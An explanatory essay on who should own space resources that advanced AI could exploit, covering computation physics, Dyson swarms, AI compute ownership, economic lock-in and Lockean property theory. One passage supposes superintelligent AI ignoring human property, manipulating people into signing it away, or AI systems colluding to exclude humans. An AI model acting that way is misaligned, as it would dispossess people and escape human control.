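# Who should control the compute, energy and matter that advanced AI could use in space

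## The resources at stake and the ways of controlling them

Compute, the capacity to run computations, requires chips, energy to run them and a way to remove the heat. Today people supply all of this on Earth, where nearly every chip, power plant and plot of land has an owner. Most of the energy and matter that could be used for compute is in space, in sunlight that misses the Earth, in other planets and asteroids, and around other stars, and nobody owns any of it. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked who should control land and minerals, and a version of the same question applies to these resources.

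Advanced AI could make control of space resources an urgent question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Robots controlled by AI could then build factories, power plants and more robots without human workers. If this is even roughly right, large-scale industry in space could arrive during the careers of today's policymakers.

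### How energy becomes computation

A computer turns electricity into heat, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that some of this heat is unavoidable. When a machine erases a bit, it resets a switch to a standard position and keeps no record of whether the switch stood at 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the disorder (entropy) inside the machine falls, and the disorder outside has to rise by at least as much. The machine pays by releasing heat. The smallest possible payment, the Landauer limit, is

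E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the figure in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI. The limit applies only to steps that destroy information. A computer that never threw any away could in principle run on less, though nobody has built a useful one.

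Present computers use about a billion times more energy than the Landauer limit, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review which also notes that the principle still has critics. The gap looks far wider for language models. *Photons = Tokens* puts it at a factor of about 10¹⁹ for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step. The two figures measure different things, because the minimum energy for a token covers only the dozen or so bits of information in the finished token and leaves out the enormous amount of arithmetic a model does to choose it. Both figures leave plenty of room for improvement, and the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is some evidence that machines could achieve part of it.

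A worked calculation connects the limit to the resources. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, that is, 2 × 10¹⁷ joules every second. Suppose that every joule went into erasing bits at 300 kelvin, with no losses at all:

2 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 7 × 10³⁷ bits erased per second.

No machine will reach that number, but at a given temperature and hardware quality, twice the energy allows twice the computation. Dividing the energy among parties with similar technology therefore also divides the compute.

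The need to shed heat also limits how much energy can be used. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and Forethought estimates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the planet receives from sunlight would warm it by tens of degrees. Heat would stop industrial growth on Earth long before fuel ran out. Machines in space can also lose heat only by radiation, because they have no air or water to carry it away. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on how computing civilisations might live around black holes, points out that this tightly limits how much power a machine can use at a given temperature.

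A colder computer can do more computation per joule but less per tonne of equipment. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit. But the heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so each square metre of radiator then sheds only a sixteenth of the heat and supports an eighth as many erasures per second.

### From the Earth's sunlight to 20 billion galaxies

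In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much power a civilisation could draw on at successively larger sizes. The table lists his figures and repeats the calculation above for each. The figures for the larger sizes cover the starlight of whole galaxies.

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of present human use | Bits erased per second at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
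| Human energy use today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 4 × 10³³ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 | 7 × 10³⁷ |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁵⁸ |
| The affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10³³ | 1.4 × 10⁶⁷ |

Even on Earth, humans use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that arrives. Forethought estimates that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would increase human energy use a hundredfold. But Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and the rest goes into space. (Forethought says two-billionths, which is about four times too high on Ord's figures.)

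Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might capture all of its star's energy. He wrote of a "spherical shell", and people still talk of Dyson spheres. A solid shell would be unstable. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, recounts that Dyson soon explained he meant a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the star, usually called a Dyson swarm.

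How much matter a swarm would need is very uncertain. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives about one Jupiter mass for the classic version and a minimum of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms at the Earth's distance from the Sun, where the pressure of sunlight would blow a thinner sheet away. That minimum is about a ten-millionth of Jupiter's mass, and less than the mass of the asteroid Vesta. It makes no allowance for heavier machinery, so it is not a building plan. Still, it suggests that a party with a modest share of the solar system's matter might intercept most of its energy. Because collectors shade anyone further out, dividing the matter and dividing the light are separate questions.

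Whether matter or energy would run short first is disputed. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, treated Dyson spheres as computers running at the Landauer limit and concluded that the best use of mass is generally to build them very small and hot. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues instead that a long-lived civilisation with limited energy would build them cold, to get the most computation from each joule, but concedes that nobody can say in advance which shortage a real civilisation would face. The most valuable resource to control would be the planets and asteroids if matter is scarce, or the star if energy is.

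The affectable universe, as Ord calls it, is the part of the universe that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that sets out today will never arrive at a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These are less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe, and the number within reach falls very slightly every year. Forethought uses a figure of 10 billion galaxies, but the difference doesn't change any of the arguments.

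Other uncertainties are much bigger. The volume within reach grows with the cube of travelling speed, so spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter they could reach at close to light speed. The boundary also depends on the standard theory of cosmic expansion; if the expansion does not keep accelerating, there may be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. The power figures may be too low because they count only starlight. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. However, about 98% of all matter is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, which nobody knows how to use.

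Reaching other stars might take little energy compared with what is available there. Most proposals use probes, uncrewed spacecraft able to settle a star system by building from local material. Forethought calculates that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun produces in a minute. This excludes slowing down at the destination, which Ord regards as a major difficulty. Even if the energy needed is thousands of times higher, whoever controls a Dyson swarm around the Sun could supply it. The division of the Sun's output might therefore largely determine who gets the resources elsewhere in space.

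There is also an argument for leaving much of this energy unused for a very long time. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin and cooling. By Ord's figures, the background will be a trillionth as warm in 500 billion years, and if the Landauer limit were the only constraint, a joule saved until then could power a trillion times as much computation. He treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such temperatures. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rejected the reasoning in 2019. According to *Slysh haloes*, they replied that the universe already contains vast reservoirs that could absorb the entropy of computation, so computing now need not use more energy than computing later. If they are wrong, an owner might have good reason to do nothing visible with a galaxy for hundreds of billions of years, which would be a problem for any rule that makes ownership depend on use.

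### What an owner has

Property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) uses the word, covers all the rules about who may have access to a resource and who controls it. Private ownership is one arrangement among several, and many lawyers follow the jurist Tony Honoré in describing it as a bundle of rights that can come apart. Four of them matter most here:

- the right to use the thing;
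- the right to exclude other people from it;
- the right to earn from it, by letting others in for a fee;
- the right to sell it or give it away.

Ordinary law often divides the rights that make up ownership. A neighbour may have a permanent right of way across a field, and a mining company may have the right to take minerals from land that belongs to someone else. These are use rights, which allow someone to use a resource without owning it, and many last for a limited time. Rights over an asteroid could be divided in the same way. One company could mine it and another could keep solar collectors in the orbit beside it, while neither could sell the asteroid.

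Not everyone accepts the view of ownership as a bundle of rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with "full liberal ownership", in which one owner holds the complete set. Some critics say that ownership is fundamentally a relation between a person and a thing, and that lawyers obscure its value to a free society when they divide it into separate rights. This objection may be fair for houses, but it has less force for Jupiter, where no one has yet received any of the rights and there is no reason to grant them all together. The right to sell deserves particular care because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a system of private property runs itself once owners can transfer what they hold, and wealth may end up spread widely or held by very few people without anyone having chosen the result.

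Ownership also differs from sovereignty, the authority to make and enforce law over a territory. A government can rule a country in which it owns hardly any land. The difference is easy to overlook on Earth because, outside Antarctica, almost every plot of land lies inside some state, whose law determines what rights the owner has. In space, a person might claim a crater that lies outside any country's territory, and treaties restrict what states may claim there.

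Someone can physically control a thing without owning it, as a thief does with a stolen car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman whose employees occupy her steel factory to keep it open against her wishes. She has lost control of the building, but she still owns it, and she gets it back by calling the police. Her ownership consists largely in other people's willingness to act on her behalf, and around a distant star there may be no one to do so.

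### Owned, unowned and commonly owned

Chips, land and power plants already have owners, and a machine remains its owner's property in space. It is less clear who owns the resources the machine uses or reaches there. A company can own a solar collector without owning the sunlight that hits it, or a probe without owning the star it reaches. Equipment also becomes hard to distinguish from those resources if the first collectors build the next ones out of asteroid metal. After a few rounds, almost all the equipment would consist of material that had no owner when the work began.

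Material in space can be treated as unowned or as commonly owned. If it is unowned, someone who takes it must show that she followed whatever rule governs claims and pushed nobody else out. Writers such as Samuel Pufendorf, in the seventeenth century, reasoned about first occupiers in this way. If it is commonly owned, it already belongs to everyone, so a person who takes part of it has to justify this to all the others, perhaps by getting their consent or by paying them. John Locke started from the view that God gave the world to people in common, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had to admit from the outset that private holdings raise a moral problem.

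Common ownership takes more than one form. A public park is open to anyone, under rules that keep access fair and prevent overuse. An army base is also public property, but the community decides through its government how to use it and who may enter. Open access to a star would not last long, because any energy one party collects is unavailable to everyone else. Somebody would soon have to set quotas, and control would gradually shift towards collective decisions of the kind that govern an army base.

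Whether Jupiter is unowned or commonly owned depends on what people owe one another before anyone has used it, which no measurement of the planet could show. Much of the disagreement over space resources is about those obligations.

Any rule for dividing these resources should be judged by four tests. The first is whether anyone, including people who could never have made a claim themselves, has a fair complaint against the resulting owner. The second is what behavior the rule encourages, since rewarding speed will produce races and rewarding use may lead people to use resources pointlessly. The third is who ends up in control after the claiming and trading are over, regardless of what the rule says. The fourth is whether someone can enforce the rule, both around the Sun, where messages take minutes or hours to arrive, and in other galaxies, where they would take millions or billions of years.

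## How today's owners could come to own space resources

Present owners could end up with most of the solar system without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company owns a large number of chips, the AI running on them designs mining robots, and the robots turn an asteroid into solar collectors. If no law forbids it and nobody interferes, the company will run the collectors and sell the power, much as it now sells computing time. After a few rounds of reinvestment, it would control far more in space than it ever did on Earth. Whether this happens depends partly on how far ahead today's owners are and whether their lead grows or shrinks.

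### Who owns and who regulates AI compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

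OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of five labs' compute use at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's main AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. If Google's five million is a quarter of the world total, the five labs together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of it. Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

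Even who owns the chips can be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that outside investors jointly own some data centres, and that others may be collateral for loans. If AI did produce great wealth in space, the developer, the cloud company and the lender might each expect part of it, under contracts written without space resources in mind.

The US government decides where many of these chips may go, and whom they may serve, without owning them. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence if that data centre provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirement still applies when a chip later changes hands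 or use. The threshold for significant compute works out at only about 760 H100s' worth of processing power. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it wanted to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting chips in third countries. The rule therefore limits an owner's rights to sell a chip and to earn from it.

American export policy has changed direction several times. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began judging each case. These changes are a reason for caution about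 any forecast that assumes the United States will keep its technology to itself for long.

### Whether a lead in AI would grow

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others economically without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He does not consider military responses.

His first argument concerns growth. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes: an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work, because output can then pay for more workers, which produce more output, which pays for more workers again. The simplest way to model this is to let the growth rate rise in proportion to output, so that an economy of size Y grows at the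 rate kY. The solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant that determines how much size speeds up growth. Take k = 0.01 and two economies with outputs of 6 and 4. If t is in years, they start out growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| t | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 15 | 6.7 | 69% |
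| 15 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 16 | 150 | 11.1 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 600 | 11.8 | 98% |

The follower does well by any ordinary standard. Its output nearly triples in 16 years, and the leader takes nothing from it. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years. Shortly afterwards, at t = 16.7, the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth. Davidson calculates that economies would have to double at least every couple of years for the leader to reach nearly all of world output before those limits slow growth. He thinks doubling in weeks is eventually possible, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

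Which economy is biggest depends on who trades with whom. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world alone therefore needs more than half of world output first. Davidson finds this plausible for the US, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, the share would be 73%.) The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

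No country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places, and if the United States were cut off from the Dutch firm ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build ASML's machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. That would be a terrible loss today, but output would recover after about 1.6 doublings, which could take weeks or months in an economy growing as fast as he imagines. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw and get terms that preserve its advantage.

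Copying is a much bigger problem for the argument, and it is the point Davidson is least sure about. Imitating a technology is much easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The example above assumes that both economies have the same k, but a fairly modest advantage from copying would cancel the whole effect. If copying the leader's inventions raised the follower's k from 0.01 to 0.015, both economies would start out growing at 6% and keep growing at the same rate as each other, so the leader's share would stay at 60%.

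Preventing rivals from catching up would be hard. They can train their own models on the outputs of an AI system that they pay to use, and they can take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by having their AI systems direct production in places like Germany. The new robots would then be in those countries. A government that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to forbid many of its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would most likely happen if the US and its allies extended their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He also considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the state. The November 2026 rule is a step towards the first scenario, but it restricts only one input to growth,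 and only for some buyers.

If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop half of its economy from breaking away. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Such an effort would be hard, and the recent history of export controls gives little reason to expect anyone to manage it.

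### Taking resources that nobody has claimed

Davidson's second argument holds even if growth doesn't favour the leader. Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses our planet, so a country that controlled most of it would dominate economically whatever happened on Earth. Suppose a country produces 60% of world output when large-scale industry in space becomes possible. If countries take space resources in proportion to their economies, its share of output stays at 60%, but if it takes all of them, its share rises to more than 99%.

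Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. A country might reach 90% of world output because its technology is temporarily better. Technology cannot improve for ever, so once the leader reached the limit, the others would catch up and its share would fall. But if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system, the others would have only a tenth of the energy even after matching its technology. This would be lock-in, an arrangement that is permanent or nearly impossible to change. When countries begin dividing the resources could therefore matter more than the rule they use.

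Davidson leaves open whether the winner would take all. One reason to think so is that machines that build more machines grow by doubling. A programme that begins four doublings before an otherwise equal rival will be 16 times as large when the raw material runs short, and will hold 94% of it. That head start is four years if the machines double every year, or four months if they double every month. A late starter can make up for the delay by investing 16 times as much at the outset, which a large country might manage against a small company but not against an equal. On the other hand, rival governments would know that losing this contest meant losing every later one, and they could threaten force before the gap became too wide. The leader might respond by promising not to infringe their sovereignty, if it could make them believe it.

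Davidson also considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to build up more physical capital than everyone else before it lost that monopoly. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company starting with $1 trillion would pass that after nine doublings, which would bring it to $512 trillion. This would take nine months if robots and factories could double every month, but nine years if they doubled every year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AI matches human workers. He later wrote that AI might be well past that level by then, which would make faster doubling more likely. No company was close to such a monopoly at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's estimated compute was only about 10% greater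 than Google DeepMind's.

### What a division by present wealth would look like

*If the stars were given out today*, a short web essay, calculates how many stars each person would receive if people divided them in proportion to what they own now. It uses a figure of $450 trillion for world wealth, from a report by the bank UBS, and does the calculation for both the 2 × 10²¹ stars in the affectable universe and the 100 billion in the Milky Way.

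| Net worth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Stars each, affectable universe | Stars each, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 3.2 billion | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 74 billion | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 600 billion | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 7.9 trillion | 400 |

In the first case, each dollar corresponds to 4.4 million stars. The 26 people with more than $50 billion would get an average of roughly five million galaxies each, if each galaxy is the size of the Milky Way. In the second case, one star corresponds to about $4,500.

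How bad this inequality looks depends heavily on how much of space is within reach. If the whole affectable universe is divided, each person in the poorest group gets about 3% of a galaxy, and it is hard to see what anyone would lack. If only the Milky Way is within reach, every six people in that group share one star. These figures are averages, so they also don't show that some people have nothing, such as the quarter of Americans who have no wealth or owe more than they own.

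Total wealth probably overstates the share of space resources most people would get, because most people's wealth is of the wrong kind. Poorer households hold much of theirs in houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. A stake in space industry would come from owning shares in companies, and in the United States the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares while the poorer half own 1%. These figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

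### Whether ownership would survive superintelligence

Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI would make ownership matter much more than it does now. Capital (everything productive besides labour) currently needs workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. Once robots can do the work, adding capital would no longer require adding workers. Capital's share of income would approach 100%, and nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when the change occurred, or to their heirs.

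Ownership would become more concentrated over time. The rich tend to save more and to earn higher returns, partly because young private companies are closed to small investors. Even a small difference in returns adds up: if two fortunes start out equal, and one grows by 20% a year and the other by 18%, the first will be more than five times as large after a century. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a milder scenario in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays as it is now.

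Either forecast extends to space only if the owners of capital use it to acquire natural resources. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, but presume it will approach 100% once technology matures and solar panels and robot factories fill the available space. At that point, owning an asteroid would be far better than owning a robot that anyone can copy. Today's shareholders would keep their position only if their companies had acquired the asteroids by then.

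One objection is that property rights are government records that matter only because a state will use force to uphold them. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work, could be stronger than any state. Wealth did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish. An AI system that cared nothing for human interests would have no reason to honour a share certificate, and even one that did care would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. Formal respect for the law would not help much if such a system could persuade people to sign their property away. AI systems might well agree to recognise each other's property, to avoid fighting, and leave humans out of the agreement.

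Defenders of the forecast answer that AI could be both obedient and powerful. Companies now train their systems to follow written instructions, which include obeying the law. If that still works with far more capable systems, governments and company boards will keep giving the orders, and many of their members have an interest in keeping money valuable. Engineers would have to conspire to replace those instructions with "obey the chief executive", and the government would have good reason to watch them. The critics reply that the instructions were written for chatbots, that present systems do not follow them reliably, and that dictators have managed harder conspiracies by appointing loyal people first. Even a successful conspiracy might preserve something like property, because the conspirators would need some way to divide the proceeds. But they would be more likely to split them equally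 among themselves than to divide them among existing shareholders.

Humans could also lose their holdings without anyone breaking the law. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, that AI systems would know about them first, and that ordinary trading might shrink the human share to almost nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep political power after their labour has lost its value by being able to cause destruction rather than to strike. The same reader doubted this because an engineered virus would threaten people far more than a state that ran on machines.

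Alexander does not think lasting ownership by today's rich is the likely outcome. He gives eight reasons for doubt, including that AI might kill everyone, and thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would tax large fortunes. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he calls rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and plenty for all.

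The two sides disagree mostly about whether humans will control superintelligence, and facts about property cannot settle that. If humans do not control it, present property titles will be worthless. If a small group controls it, that group will decide what titles are worth. Titles will keep their value only where states or other institutions continue to enforce them. Any institution able to protect a claim to a galaxy against superintelligent rivals could also tax the claim, limit it or refuse to recognise it, so present ownership will carry over into space only if those with the power to prevent it allow it.

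### Whether it should

A forecast that ownership will persist doesn't make that outcome desirable. Trammell and Patel predict that ownership will become extremely concentrated, and they propose a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital to prevent this. They add that the tax would be harder to collect on capital in space, because owners could put that capital beyond any country's jurisdiction.

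The best case for letting present holdings carry over is that people plan their lives around what they own, and that powerful people are less likely to fight over a new arrangement if they keep their place in it. This is a serious argument for leaving someone's house or pension alone, but it is much weaker for Jupiter, because nobody has planned a life around owning Jupiter and dividing it some other way takes nothing from anyone. The first expeditions may not happen unless their investors get a return, but a few decades of profit might be enough to attract them. For years, OpenAI raised money from investors even though it had capped their returns at 100 times their stake.

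Expecting shares to freeze may also do harm before any freeze. Someone who believes the next few years will fix her family's position forever has a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose any safety rule that might delay her gains. Alexander tells such people to relax, since the worst that could happen to them in his oligarchic future is owning a terraformed moon. That reassurance depends on extra resources being luxuries. If people could one day live as software, more energy would mean a longer life, and someone with a thousandth of another person's energy might live a thousandth as long. Even if the initial division were fair, the same gap could emerge as people sold their shares. This is one complaint about the AI 2040 plan, which would let people sell the claims they received.

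A company that owns the machines on an asteroid still needs a separate reason why the asteroid should be its property. It would most likely argue that its machines got there first.

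## Claiming a resource by being the first to use it

Arriving first could support a claim to a resource in two ways. The newcomer might earn the resource by working on it, or everyone might be better off with a rule that quickly settles who gets what, even if she has earned nothing. People who want to own parts of space usually make the first argument. It is called homesteading, which means gaining ownership of an unowned thing by working on it or putting it to use, and nearly every version goes back to John Locke.

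### Locke's argument and its descendants

Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), set out to show how people could come to own parts of a world that God had given to everyone, without first asking everyone. Put as a list, the argument of his fifth chapter runs as follows:

1. Every person owns herself, and therefore owns her labour.
2. When she works on something in its natural state, she mixes her labour with it.
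3. Someone who mixes what she owns with a thing that is nobody's private property gains a right to that thing, and the right excludes other people.
4. She may take only as much as she can use before it spoils.
5. She must leave "enough, and as good" for others.
6. Within those limits, therefore, what she has worked on is hers, and nobody else has to consent.

The requirement to leave enough for others is now called the Lockean proviso. Locke applied the same reasoning to land as to acorns and apples. A man owns as much ground as he tills, plants and improves, provided he can use what it produces. If he fences in a field and lets the grass rot, anyone else may take the field. This rule limits waste but not how much a man may own. He may swap plums that would rot in a week for nuts that last a year, or for gold that lasts forever, and accumulate as much as he likes.

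Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, kept the premises about labour and dropped both limits. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he quotes Locke's sentence about mixing labour but stops just before the words about leaving enough for others. He also held that the first user keeps the land for ever. In *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), he insists that a man who clears some land, finds it unprofitable and abandons it to the weeds still owns it, as do his heirs. By contrast, the jurist William Blackstone wrote in *Blackstone on Property* (1753) that, under the natural rule, the first person to use a piece of ground acquired a "transient property" that lasted only as long as the use did.

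Robert Nozick, who is often grouped with Rothbard, was much less sure that labour explains how people come to own things. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he raises several objections to labour-mixing and answers few of them. He does commit himself to a weaker proviso, that nobody can gain permanent ownership of a thing if other people end up worse off because they may no longer use it. Losing the chance to become an owner does not count as being worse off, and the taker can compensate people for any other loss.

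In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume traces property to the need to stop people fighting over possessions, rather than to labour. People could try giving each thing to whoever would make the best use of it, but they would never agree on who that was. So they settle on general rules, even if a miser then keeps something entirely useless to him. One of these rules is first possession, by which an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first. Hume thought people found this rule natural because they dislike leaving ownership undecided even for a moment, and the first person to take a thing gets the most attention.

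### Why work would make a thing yours

Nozick's best-known objection to the idea that people come to own a resource by mixing their labour with it involves a can of tomato juice. If he pours juice he owns into the sea and it spreads evenly through the water, he has mixed something he owns with something he doesn't, yet he loses the juice rather than gaining the sea. He asks why mixing labour with a resource should be any different.

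One might answer that a farmer puts a lot of work into a small field, whereas the juice is a trace in an ocean. That would support the farmer's claim to the field, but it would count against claiming a star by putting some machines near it.

Hume had already complained that "mixing" labour with land is only a figure of speech, since all a farmer really does is change the field. He pointed out that people also take possession of a meadow by letting their cattle graze on it, which involves no labour of their own. He also thought the argument needlessly relied on a separate rule, that whatever is joined to my property becomes mine, because changing a thing already connects me to it directly.

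A better defence is that labour creates most of a thing's value. Locke thought it produced at least nine-tenths of the value of useful things, and more probably ninety-nine hundredths. An English acre produced five pounds' worth of wheat a year, while he estimated that an equally good acre in America was worth less than a thousandth of that. If labour creates nearly all the value, giving the labourer the whole thing seems to give them only slightly more than they created.

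Locke estimates how much of a thing's value comes from labour by imagining the labour removed and crediting labour with the value lost. The same method would credit nature with everything. A solar collector produces no power without starlight, so by this reasoning its entire output comes from the star. When two things are both necessary, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. Nozick asks why, if the argument rests on added value, the worker gets the whole object and not just the value she added. He doubted that anyone had a workable scheme for owning only the added value.

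Rothbard rejected the view that workers can own their products but not the land. He argued that nobody can make anything without natural materials, if only somewhere to stand, so anyone who can't own natural materials can't own products either. This doesn't follow, since a baker who rents her kitchen still owns her bread. Similarly, a right to use a star would be enough for a company to own its collectors and sell their power, without anyone owning the star.

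Locke also argued that people must be able to take what they need to survive without everyone's consent, because a hungry man who needed the consent of all mankind before eating an acorn would starve. This is persuasive for food, but a company can survive while it waits for permission to enclose a star, and people who can build interstellar probes could presumably organise a vote on it. Locke accepted an exception for land that the law had left open by agreement, such as an English common, where nobody could fence off a part without the other commoners' consent. If people agreed to hold space in common before anyone used it, his theory would forbid taking it by labour.

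Hume's version avoids all of these objections but proves much less. He wants a rule that people can see, apply and agree on. First possession would do, and so might a lottery or equal shares. When he explained why people founding a society would let everyone keep what they already held, he relied partly on habit, since we hate to part with what we have long enjoyed and can easily live without what we have never had. That reason doesn't apply to stars that nobody has used. A convention also needs several parties who would otherwise quarrel, and if only one company could reach other stars, it would have little to gain from any agreement.

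### How far a claim reaches

Even if first use creates ownership, it is unclear how much the first user would own. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet, or the whole uninhabited universe. He considers whether she would own the smallest area in which she has reduced disorder, or perhaps increased value. If a company built a swarm of solar-powered computers, most of the new order would be inside the machines, so under the first test it would own only its machines. But a supply of cheap power would make every asteroid in the system more valuable, so under the second test the company might own them all.

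Rothbard held that people must use a resource to claim it, so Columbus could not claim a continent by landing on it, or even the part he could see. In his view, anyone who claimed land without using it would wrong whoever later did use it. In Rothbard (1982), *Property Rights and Air Pollution*, the first user gets one "technological unit" of the resource, meaning as much as the use requires. A radio station owns a frequency wide enough to avoid interference, over the distance its signal travels. A landowner does not own all the sky above his land, despite an old legal maxim that his property extends up to heaven, because he isn't using it.

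Rothbard would let judges and arbitrators who know the industry decide the size of the unit, though he admits that American governments often got it wrong. The homestead law gave each settler 160 acres, which suited farms but was far too small for ranching on the dry prairie. A deeper problem is that the unit depends on what the claimant wants to do. A single collector needs only an orbit and a clear line to the star, while a machine that draws fuel out of the star might need the entire star. A company could therefore enlarge its claim by choosing a use that requires more of the resource.

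Hume thought there was no right answer to how much the first person to occupy land should own. In his example, a person who lands on a small deserted island owns all of it at once. If the island is as big as Great Britain, he owns only what he immediately occupies, but a large group of colonists would own the whole island from the moment they landed. Hume attributed these judgments to imagination, because we easily picture a small island as one thing and we match the size of the holding to the size of the party.

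International tribunals have followed a similar rule for territory. White (1998), in *Real Property Rights in Outer Space*, reports that a state needs to show less control over a place that is small, remote and uninhabited, and that the area it claims should be a natural unit. A distant star system is not small, but it is remote, uninhabited and set apart by trillions of kilometres of nearly empty space. If people applied the rules they use for islands to star systems, a very slight act might secure more energy than anyone has ever owned.

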